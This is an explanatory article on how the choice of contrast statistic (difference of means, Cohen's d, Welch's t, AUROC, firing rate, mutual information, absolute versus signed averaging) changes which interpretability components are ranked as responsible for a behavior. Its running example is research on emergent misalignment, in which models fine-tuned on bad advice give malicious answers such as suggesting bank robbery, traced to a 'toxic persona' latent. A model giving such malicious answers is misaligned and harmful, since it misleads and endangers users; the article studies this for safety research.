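# How the choice of contrast statistic changes which model components are labeled responsible for a behavior

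## What does it mean to find the components behind a behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. They often study large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often start by asking which parts produce a particular behavior, such as refusing a request or writing insecure code. To answer this, they usually measure every part in a condition where the behavior appears and in another where it does not. They then combine the measurements into one score per part and keep the parts with the highest scores. The formula for the score is called the contrast statistic. It may be the difference between the averages in the two conditions, or that difference divided by a measure of spread, and different formulas can rank different parts highest.

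### The parts that researchers score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream, and the model turns its final value into a prediction of the next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way for a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training.

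A component is any part of the model that researchers can score. A layer output, the whole vector as it leaves a layer, is a large component. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between tokens by adding a weighted mixture of earlier tokens' contents to the current one. A feed-forward block, made up of neurons, then works on each token separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a neuron by two sets of weights. One turns the incoming vector into a single number, and the other is a vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to that number. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" more loosely, for any single coordinate of any hidden vector.

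Neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may activate for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set, whose entries are called latents. Each latent has a fixed direction and an activation, which is the amount of that direction present at a given token. Most latents have an activation of zero on most tokens.

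An edge is a connection between two components, such as the path from the output of an attention head in layer 5 to the feed-forward block in layer 12. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate such parts, treats edges as abstract objects that represent the flow of information between two components.

These components are measured in different ways. Neurons, single coordinates and latents are units, which have one number per token, so a difference of averages applies to them directly. An attention head produces a vector, so researchers first summarize the head as a number, such as the length of its output or the weight it places on chosen tokens. An edge has no activation of its own, so researchers score it by estimating how the model's output would change if they altered what passes along it.

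### From two conditions to a shortlist

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), shows the whole procedure at scale. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow training that Betley and colleagues discovered. After fine-tuning (further training) on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents behind the change, following the common order of steps.

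1. Choose the conditions. Researchers normally pick target inputs, which involve the behavior, and control inputs, which do not. The control shapes the result as much as the target does. In one standard task the model must work out which of two people in a sentence received an apple. If the control sentence swaps in a random name, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the comparison isolates the choice of the right person over a random one, which is a narrower thing than producing the right name. Wang and colleagues kept the inputs the same, 44 open-ended prompts, and changed the model: the misaligned model was the target condition and the original GPT-4o the control.

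2. Record a value for every component on every input. The SAE in this study had 2.1 million latents at the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 64 of them active on any one token.

3. Pool over tokens. A latent has a value at each token, and a ranking needs one value per input or per condition. Suppose a latent reaches 10 on one token in a hundred and stays at 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its maximum is 10, so the choice of pooling can decide whether it looks negligible or prominent. For their ranking, Wang and colleagues took the mean over all tokens outside the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

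4. Compute the contrast statistic and rank. The study used the signed difference, average activation after fine-tuning minus average activation before, and averaged it over nine misaligned models. The number of each latent is its place in this order, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

5. Select. Some researchers keep every component above a threshold. Others keep the k highest, whatever their scores, which is top-k selection. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000.

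6. Test by intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution; steering adds a direction to the activations. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at one fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of activations in that layer, and had another model grade the answers for misalignment. They took the 40 latents with the strongest effect, tried each at 15 strengths, and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten latents came out of this as the strongest controls on misalignment. At the head of them was #10, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and which they named the "toxic persona" latent.

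Work across the field follows the same two steps, scoring every component and then selecting a subset. Arad and colleagues describe this as the typical pipeline for finding circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a task. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes earlier steering work as scoring each latent with a statistic that relates it to the behavior, then keeping the top k. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the select-then-steer sequence on models with public weights.

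The intervention comes last because it takes so much computation. Each component needs its own run of the model, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. Steering also requires sampling many answers and grading them. Doing this for all 2.1 million latents would have taken too much computation, so a statistic that was quick to calculate had to narrow the candidates first.

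### How the first ranking limits what comes later

Wang and colleagues ran the steering test on only one latent in 2,100. The ten that passed had ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by activation difference, so the result depended heavily on the length of the shortlist. If they had steered with only the top ten, they would have found one of these latents, and with the top hundred, four. The size of the activation difference was useful for choosing which latents to test, but it was a poor guide to which of those had the strongest causal effect.

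The ranking also ran from the largest increase in activation downward, so a latent that fine-tuning had suppressed could not appear in the first 1,000. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, applied the same steering test to the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. Several of them could restore good behavior. The first study's causal test was sound but had not included the most effective one, the latent with the largest decrease, which is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models.

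Changing the data also changes the ranking. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using examples from the fine-tuning datasets instead of the 44 prompts. Two of their ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. The toxic persona latent fell from 10th to 58th, so it would still make a shortlist of 1,000 but not one of 50. The four latents with the strongest steering effects all stayed in the top 100, so the large shortlist made the main finding less sensitive to the choice of data. However, it would still miss a latent whose average activation hardly changes, even if that latent strongly affects the output.

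### Activation and attribution

That last possibility led two members of the OpenAI team to contrast attribution scores instead of activations. An activation shows how a component responds to the input, but not what the rest of the network does with that response. Because a later layer may cancel the response, Zhang and colleagues treat activation size as a first-pass screen. An attribution score estimates the component's effect on the output.

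Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from an ablation. Take a prompt and a completion that shows the behavior. Replace the amount of a latent's direction in the activations with its average over a wide range of prompts, and see how far the model's loss on the completion rises. (The loss is lower when the model gives the completion a higher probability.) A large rise means that the latent had been making the completion more likely. Since a separate run for each of two million latents would cost too much, they approximate the rise with a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the activations change:

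δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one token, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. Suppose the activation at some token contains 3 units of a latent's direction, compared with an average of 1, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit added. The latent's attribution score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent returned to its average. Another latent might have 9 units, compared with an average of 1, but a gradient of zero along its direction. A contrast of activations could rank this latent first even though its attribution score is zero.

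The gradient alone picks out latents that could produce the completion if their activation were increased. Multiplying by the distance from the average restricts the score to latents that were unusually active or inactive on the prompt.

Attribution scores can be contrasted in the same way as activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled 35 pairs of completions from a single misaligned model, each pair containing a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference did. This suggests an advantage for attribution, but the two rankings also used different conditions. The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared misaligned and aligned completions from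 one model, so some of the gain may come from the better-matched conditions.

Attribution is an estimate that relies on the gradient staying roughly constant between the actual value and the average. It can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off and the local gradient is close to zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) discusses several known failures of this shortcut, which has nonetheless become a standard tool for locating components. A high attribution score is a reason to run the intervention but doesn't replace it.

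### Three meanings of "responsible"

Researchers who report that a component is responsible for a behavior may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the component differs between the two conditions, which is all that a ranking by activation difference establishes. Latent #10 was more active after training on bad advice, but latents that reflect the subject matter or style of the new training data presumably were too. Comparing models across many subjects, and against models trained on correct advice, makes it less likely that subject matter or style explains the change in #10, but does not rule out those explanations for the other latents in the ranking.

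A stronger claim is that the component predicts the behavior. A difference in averages is not enough to show this, because the individual values can overlap so heavily that no threshold separates the conditions. In the main comparison, the increase in latent #10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the test prompts. But #10 was barely active in some models that Wang and colleagues trained on human-written data, even though the grader marked some of the models' answers as misaligned. Many of those answers were close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues suspect a different phenomenon produced them. If so, the latent predicts only one of the ways models come to give bad answers.

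The strongest of the three is that changing the component changes the behavior. Adding the direction of #10 to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. The effect also depends on whether a component is turned up or down. Many of the latents that best restored good behavior when researchers turned them up caused little misalignment when turned down.

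*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, in which evidence of association alone cannot support a claim about intervention. "Differs" and "predicts" are both claims of association. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then that layer contains information about refusal, but an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also found that the same latent rarely both tracks the input well and drives the output well.

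A successful edit supports a claim about that edit on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues would not infer from it that the component is the only mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. They also treat as a separate question whether one particular malicious answer would have been harmless had latent #10 been inactive, which an average over 44 prompts does not settle.

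## What does each contrast statistic measure?

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by the signed difference, which is one of at least seven contrast statistics in use. Five invented units are enough to make the statistics disagree. Each unit has one value for each of 100 target inputs and 100 control inputs:

- A averages 32 on target inputs and 30 on controls. Its standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a value from the average, is 8 in each condition.
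- B averages 0.5 on target inputs and 0.3 on controls, with an SD of 0.1.
- C averages 7 on target inputs and 10 on controls, with an SD of 2.
- D has a value of 10 on five target inputs and zero on every other input, like a latent that rarely fires.
- E averages −3 on target inputs and +3 on controls, with an SD of 1. SAE latents normally can't go below zero, but neurons and coordinates can.

The values of A, B, C and E follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

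### Statistics that compare averages

Let m₁ and m₂ be a unit's average on target and control inputs, s₁ and s₂ its SDs, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of inputs. The two simplest statistics are

signed difference = m₁ − m₂

absolute difference = |m₁ − m₂|

The signed difference gives high scores to units that are more active on target inputs. The absolute difference also gives high scores to units that are less active on those inputs, such as C and E.

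Cohen's d expresses the signed difference as a number of SDs:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

The divisor s is the pooled SD, which combines the variances (squared SDs) of the two conditions and gives more weight to the larger group. B rises by only 0.2, but that is two of its SDs, so its d is 2. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used d to look for latents involved in reasoning. It compared text with and without reasoning, took each latent's highest activation in each text, and kept the 100 latents with the largest d.

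Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that the name "Cohen's d" covers several formulas. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* divides by √(s₁² + s₂²). With groups of equal size, this makes every score smaller by a factor of √2 than dividing by the pooled SD would, but doesn't change the ranking. Switching to Glass's Δ, a relative of d that usually divides by the control group's SD alone, matters more. Lakens recommends it when the two SDs differ substantially, but D is zero on every control input, so its control SD is zero and its Glass's Δ has no finite value.

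Welch's t divides the signed difference by its standard error, an estimate of how much the difference would vary if researchers repeated the measurement on fresh inputs:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Student's t assumes that both conditions have the same variance. *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* recommends Welch's version as the default because it performs better when the conditions differ in both sample size and variance.

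### When t and d give the same ranking

Suppose both conditions have n inputs. The two variances then have equal weight in the pooled SD, so s² = (s₁² + s₂²)/2, and s₁² + s₂² = 2s². Putting this into Welch's formula gives

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/n) = (m₁ − m₂) / (s × √(2/n)) = d × √(n/2)

The t-statistic equals d times √(n/2), where n is the number of inputs per condition. This factor is the same for every unit, so t and d rank the units identically, even if the distributions aren't normal or the variances are unequal. With 100 inputs per condition, t is 7.07 times d. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about false photographs to find units involved in reasoning about other minds. With 10 inputs per condition, t is 2.24 times d, and top-k selection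 returns the same units with either statistic.

When the two groups differ in size, Welch's t and d can rank units differently. Student's t and d still rank units identically as long as every unit has the same n₁ and n₂, because d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) (Lakens). For example, suppose there are 20 target inputs and 200 controls, and units P and Q both average 1 higher on target inputs. P has an SD of 3 on target inputs and 1 on controls, and Q has the reverse.

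| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Welch's t | 1.48 | 3.24 |

P ranks higher on d because the pooled SD mostly reflects the 200 controls, where P varies little. Q ranks higher on t because P's scatter is in the group of only 20 inputs, where it makes the average much less certain than the same scatter would among 200.

The rankings can also differ when n varies by unit, for instance because researchers leave out inputs that don't activate a unit. A unit with a d of 0.5 and 50 inputs per condition has a t of 2.5, while a unit with a d of 0.3 and 200 inputs per condition has a t of 3, so the first ranks higher by d and the second ranks higher by t.

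Pairing is a less obvious exception. Because Wang and colleagues ran the original and misaligned models on the same prompts, each value in one condition has a partner in the other. A paired t-test works on the differences within pairs, and the spread of those differences depends on the correlation r between partners. When the two SDs are equal, the formula that Lakens gives for this spread leads to

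t = d × √(n / (2(1 − r)))

If two units have the same d, but one has a correlation of 0.9 between its paired values and the other has no correlation, the first unit's paired t is about three times as large. This correlation differs from unit to unit, so paired t and d can rank units differently even when the groups are the same size.

Some researchers rank by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. Converting Welch's t to a p-value requires the degrees of freedom, which depend on how the variance is divided between the conditions. With 100 inputs in each condition, they range from 99, when one condition has no variance, to 198, when the variances are equal. D has 99 degrees of freedom and a t of 2.28, so its two-sided p-value is 0.0246. A unit with equal variances and a t of 2.27 would have a p-value of 0.0243 and rank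 ahead of D. With groups of this size, ranking by p-value instead of t changes the order only of units whose t-values are almost equal.

### Statistics that use order, firing or information

AUROC depends only on which values are higher. Pair every target input with every control input, which makes 10,000 pairs here, and count the pairs in which the target value is higher:

AUROC = (pairs with target higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₂)

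A score of 0.5 means neither condition tends to have higher values. A score of 1 means every target value exceeds every control value, and 0 means the reverse. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of target inputs above each possible threshold against the share of control inputs above it. *ULV*, which presents a method for comparing groups of single cells, notes that this area is identical to the pair count with half credit for ties.

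The rule for ties matters for latents because they are exactly zero on most inputs. D is higher on the target input in 5% of pairs and tied in the other 95%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525. The formula that Ma and colleagues print for AUROC gives ties no credit. Applied literally, it would give D a score of 0.05, which would wrongly suggest that D is usually lower on target inputs, when in fact it fires only on them.

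If a unit's values are normally distributed in both conditions and the groups are equal in size, AUROC follows from d. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x SDs above its average. A, with a d of 0.25, therefore has an AUROC of 0.57. The formula worked well on the ages of 9,298 heart-attack patients: age predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.760. In simulations its errors grew as the distributions became more skewed. D is an extreme case, for which the formula would give 0.59 instead of 0.525. As Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) note in *Not normal*, this kind of probability is a fixed function of d under normality. Outside that case, AUROC and d can rank units differently.

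The difference in firing rate depends only on whether a unit is active:

firing-rate difference = f₁ − f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of target and control inputs on which the unit's value is above zero. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this statistic to find latents that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from entities it cannot. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They calculated the difference separately for basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by the lowest of its four differences. A latent that responded only to known basketball players would rank low. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

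Ma and colleagues tried a ratio instead, (f₁ + 0.01)/(f₂ + 0.01), and counted a unit as firing when its activation exceeded a small threshold rather than zero. The added 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio favors rarely firing units more than a difference does. Unit D fires on 5% of target inputs and no controls, so its difference is 0.05 and its ratio is 6. A unit that fires on 50% of target inputs and 40% of controls has twice D's difference but a ratio of only about 1.2.

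Mutual information measures how much a unit's value reveals about the condition. If Z is the value and Y the condition, then

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) × log₂[P(z, y) / (P(z) × P(y))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of value z and condition y. P(z, y) is the probability of the combination, and P(z) × P(y) is what that probability would be if value and condition were unrelated. The result is in bits. With equal groups it runs from 0, when the value reveals nothing, to 1, when the value always identifies the condition. Activations vary continuously, so researchers have to estimate it, often by sorting the values into bins.

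A change in a distribution's shape can raise mutual information even if the average stays the same. Suppose a unit is always at 5 on control inputs and alternates between 2 and 8 on target inputs. Its signed difference, d, t and firing-rate difference are all zero, and its AUROC is 0.5, but its mutual information is 1 bit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) makes a related criticism of comparisons that use only averages or on/off firing, and proposes a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different whole distributions are. For two conditions of equal size, the square of this distance is the mutual information. Simulations by Perugini and colleagues support the idea that whole distributions contain extra information. Across 48 simulated conditions, a measure of distribution overlap had correlations of only 0.43 to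 0.58 with d and two other measures derived from it.

Mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show which condition a latent favors. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) uses prompts containing a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and contrasts answers that follow the passage with answers that follow the model's memory. Its method first keeps the latents with the highest mutual information, then determines which kind of answer each one favors. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does the second step by comparing average activations. That comparison would give no direction for the unit that alternates between 2 and 8.

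Researchers also combine statistics. For example, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests a method that keeps only the latents selected by both the difference in averages and the difference in firing rate.

### Rescaling, outliers and larger samples

Three changes to the data show what each statistic depends on.

| Statistic | Multiply all of a unit's values by 10 | Make one target value extremely high | Add more inputs of the same kind |
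|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | 10 times as large | Rises without limit | Settles |
| Absolute difference | 10 times as large | Eventually rises without limit | Settles |
| Cohen's d | No change | Approaches √(2/n) | Settles |
| Welch's t | No change | Approaches 1 | Grows with √n if the averages differ |
| AUROC | No change | Changes by at most 1/n | Settles |
| Firing-rate difference | No change if the threshold is zero | Changes by at most 1/n | Settles |
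| Mutual information | No change if the bins rescale too | Depends on the bins | Settles, usually from above |

Rescaling a latent changes its signed difference but not its d. If B's values were 100 times as large, they would average 50 and 30 with an SD of 10. B's signed difference would rise from 0.2 to 20, well above A's 2, but its d would still be 2. A latent's scale can be arbitrary. Doubling its activations and halving the length of its direction doubles the signed difference but leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by giving every direction the same length, so that the signed difference measures how far the latent moves the reconstruction. AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the values, such as taking logarithms of positive activations, although this would usually change d.

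Suppose one of B's target values is an outlier of 10 instead of about 0.5. The signed difference rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which makes B look more responsive. But the outlier increases the spread even more, so d falls from 2 to 0.43 and t from 14.1 to 3.1. AUROC changes by less than 0.001 because B's target values already exceeded most of the control values. For a very large outlier of size M, the difference in averages is about M/n. The target variance is about M²/n, so the standard error is also about M/n, and t approaches 1 however well the unit separated the conditions without the outlier.

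The effect on mutual information depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width between 0 and 10, all of B's ordinary values would fall into the lowest bin, and its mutual information would drop from about 0.49 bits to 0.005. Bins that each hold the same number of values would largely prevent this drop.

If unit A's averages and SDs stay the same, its t grows with the sample size while its d stays at 0.25. Its t is 1.77 with 100 inputs per condition, 3.54 with 400 and 17.7 with 10,000. A rule that keeps every unit with a t above 3 would therefore reject A with 100 inputs per condition but keep it with 400 or 10,000. Top-k selection by t would not change, because a larger sample multiplies every unit's t by the same factor when all units share the same inputs.

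Small samples also bias some of the scores. Because mutual information can't be negative, chance differences push the estimate for an unrelated unit above zero. Cohen's d also tends to be slightly too large. Lakens gives a correction, known as Hedges's g, that multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). This lowers d by about 4% with 10 inputs per condition and 0.4% with 100. The correction doesn't change how units rank if they all have the same number of inputs.

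### Five units and four different winners

Applying the formulas to the five units gives these scores:

| Statistic | A | B | C | D | E | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | 2 | 0.2 | −3 | 0.5 | −6 | A, D, B, C, E |
| Absolute difference | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | E, C, A, D, B |
| Cohen's d | 0.25 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 0.32 | −6.00 | B, D, A, C, E |
| Welch's t | 1.77 | 14.14 | −10.61 | 2.28 | −42.43 | B, D, A, C, E |
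| AUROC | 0.570 | 0.921 | 0.144 | 0.525 | 0.000 | B, A, D, C, E |
| Firing-rate difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −1.00 | D first, E last |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.99 | E, B, C, D, A |

Depending on the statistic, a researcher who kept only the top unit could report A, B, D or E as the one most associated with the behavior. B ranks first by signed d and last by absolute difference.

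The signed and absolute differences measure how far a unit moves on its own scale. A ranks first on signed difference because its values are large, and a small relative change in a large number can exceed a large relative change in a small one. Welch's t reflects how reliably that movement was measured. A's increase is the largest but also the least certain. Its p-value is 0.08, so chance could plausibly have produced the whole difference.

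Cohen's d and AUROC measure how well a unit separates the conditions. The firing-rate difference measures how much more often the unit is active in one condition than in the other. Units A, B and C are above zero on nearly every input in both conditions, so they score almost exactly zero. Mutual information measures how well the unit's value identifies the condition, whether that value rises or falls. It therefore ranks E first, as the absolute difference does, but ranks B second instead of last.

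Biologists found the same disagreement when looking for genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. They can rank genes by fold change, the ratio of average activity in the two groups, or by t. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* reports that the two methods produced lists with little in common. Fold change was also much more consistent than t between laboratories, so dividing by an estimate of noise, as t does, doesn't always make a ranking more repeatable.

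Even statistics that measure separation can rank components differently, as d and AUROC do with A and D. D averages 0.5 on target inputs, with a variance of 4.80, and is always zero on controls. Its pooled SD is therefore √2.40 = 1.55 and its d is 0.5/1.55 = 0.32, higher than A's 0.25. But A has the higher AUROC, 0.570 to D's 0.525, because D's values tie in 95% of target-control pairs, while A's small shift affects all of its values. Ma and colleagues required a d of at least 0.3 and an AUROC of at least 0.6, among other conditions. B would meet both of these requirements, D would meet only the one for d, and A would meet neither.

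Whether A or D is the better candidate depends on what the researcher wants to know. In this sample, D fires only on target inputs, but on just 5 of the 100. A responds to every input, but its value on any one input is weak evidence of that input's condition. Even a value of 56, three SDs above A's target average, favors the target condition by only about 2 to 1.

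## When does ignoring the sign change the result?

Of the five invented units, E ranks last by signed difference and first by absolute difference, because its values fall by 6 on target inputs. The ranking also depends on when researchers drop the sign. They can take the absolute value of each activation, each input's score, or the average score. All three methods are called "absolute", but they can rank different components first.

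### Three calculations called "absolute"

Some researchers take the size of each activation before they compare the conditions:

activation-size difference = average of |target values| − average of |control values|

E averages −3 on target inputs and +3 on controls, with the same spread. Its average size is the same in both conditions, so its score is zero, even though the condition can be identified from its value almost every time. Conversely, a unit that averages zero in both conditions, with an SD of 2 on target inputs and 1 on controls, has a signed difference of zero but can have a positive score. If its values are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8 SDs, so the unit scores 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. Some contrast localizers, the kind of method Jamaa and colleagues tested, use activation size. SAE latents normally can't go below zero, so ignoring the sign doesn't change their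 scores.

The other two calculations need a separate score for each input, such as an attribution score. If a component scores s₁ to sₙ on n inputs, then

average size = (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|) / n

size of the average = |s₁ + … + sₙ| / n

The average size is never the smaller of the two, and they are equal only when no two scores have opposite signs. Three more invented components show how far apart they can be:

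| Component | Score on each input | Signed average | Size of the average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +0.5 on every input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | +1 on half, −1 on the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | −0.8 on every input | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

F ranks first by signed average, H by the size of the average, and G by average size.

The name "edge attribution patching" doesn't always refer to the same calculation. The method gives each edge a score for every pair of prompts, an original and an altered version. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), which introduced the method, takes the absolute value of each score before averaging across pairs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which uses later versions of the method, averages the signed scores first, then keeps the edges whose averages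 are largest in absolute value. An edge that behaved like G would rank high under the 2023 procedure and last under the 2026 one.

### When positive and negative scores cancel

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) define a component's contribution as the size of its average effect, but they estimate it with the average size of its effects. The effect is the change in the model's output when they replace the component's activation with its activation on another prompt. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, too many to measure exactly one at a time. The researchers instead rank the components with a gradient estimate and run the exact test from the top of the list down. Ranking a component too high only adds one unnecessary test, but they may never test one that ranks too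 low. They therefore average sizes, which stops positive and negative estimates from cancelling and pushing an important component down the list.

They measure how much cancellation there is with a ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |s₁ + … + sₙ| / (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)

The ratio is 0 for F and H and 1 for G. A component that scores +3 on 60% of inputs and −1 on the other 40% has a signed average of 1.4 and an average size of 2.2, so its ratio is 1 − 1.4/2.2, or about 0.36. Kramár and colleagues report that cancellation was frequent on the indirect-object task, in which the model must name the person who received something. They did not test how many important components they would have missed by averaging signed scores.

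Frequent cancellation may mean that the dataset mixes inputs the model handles differently. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "the books on the table". The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one shared almost no edges with the circuits for the other. In one case, they found a circuit on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage a plural verb, but this made the singular more likely. Averaging signed scores over both groups could make such edges look unimportant. Researchers who know the templates can avoid this by averaging signed scores within each template and then taking absolute values.

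Effects can also cancel within a single input, and neither way of averaging over inputs would fix this. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If a gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In one experiment, this raised the estimates for three components that had been badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

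### Why averaging sizes favors noisy components

Preventing cancellation has a cost. Suppose a component has no effect on average, and its scores follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. Then

expected average size = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

expected size of the average = σ × √(2/π) / √n ≈ 0.8σ/√n

If σ is 1, the average size of the pure-noise component's effect is about 0.8 for any number of inputs. The size of its average effect is about 0.08 with 100 inputs and 0.008 with 10,000. Component F has a steady effect of 0.5, so it would rank below the pure-noise component by average size, even with unlimited data. F would be expected to rank higher by the size of the average with as few as three inputs.

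Noise also inflates the average absolute score of components with real effects. For normally distributed scores, this average exceeds the true mean effect by less than 1% when the standard deviation is half the mean, by 17% when it equals the mean, and by 79% when it is twice the mean.

These ratios matter because estimated scores often vary more, relative to their mean, than exact ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual inputs with its gradient estimate. The SD of the exact effects was often close to half the mean, while the SD of the estimates was often larger than the mean. Averaging absolute values would therefore distort the exact effects very little, but it could inflate many of the estimates by 17% or more.

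So the bias is worst for the kind of score that Kramár and colleagues average. Their exact tests would catch the resulting false positives. A researcher who keeps the top k edges without running such tests would do better to average the signed scores first, at the risk of missing components like G.

We also can't tell from the average size whether G is noisy or helps on half the inputs and hurts on the rest. Exact effects have no estimation error for a given pair of prompts, so measuring them on a few inputs of each kind would show which is true.

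### What a negative score means

The best-known components with negative scores are two attention heads in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

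They then replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Doing this to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) sharply reduced the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Doing the same to heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the logit difference. These heads also attend to names but lower their scores, so the researchers called them "negative name movers". They speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge, since a confident wrong answer produces a large loss.

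In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found a more specific role for head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they kept only this behavior, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. Removing the head's entire contribution made the model's predictions worse overall. The head has a negative score on the indirect-object task because the repeated word is the right answer there.

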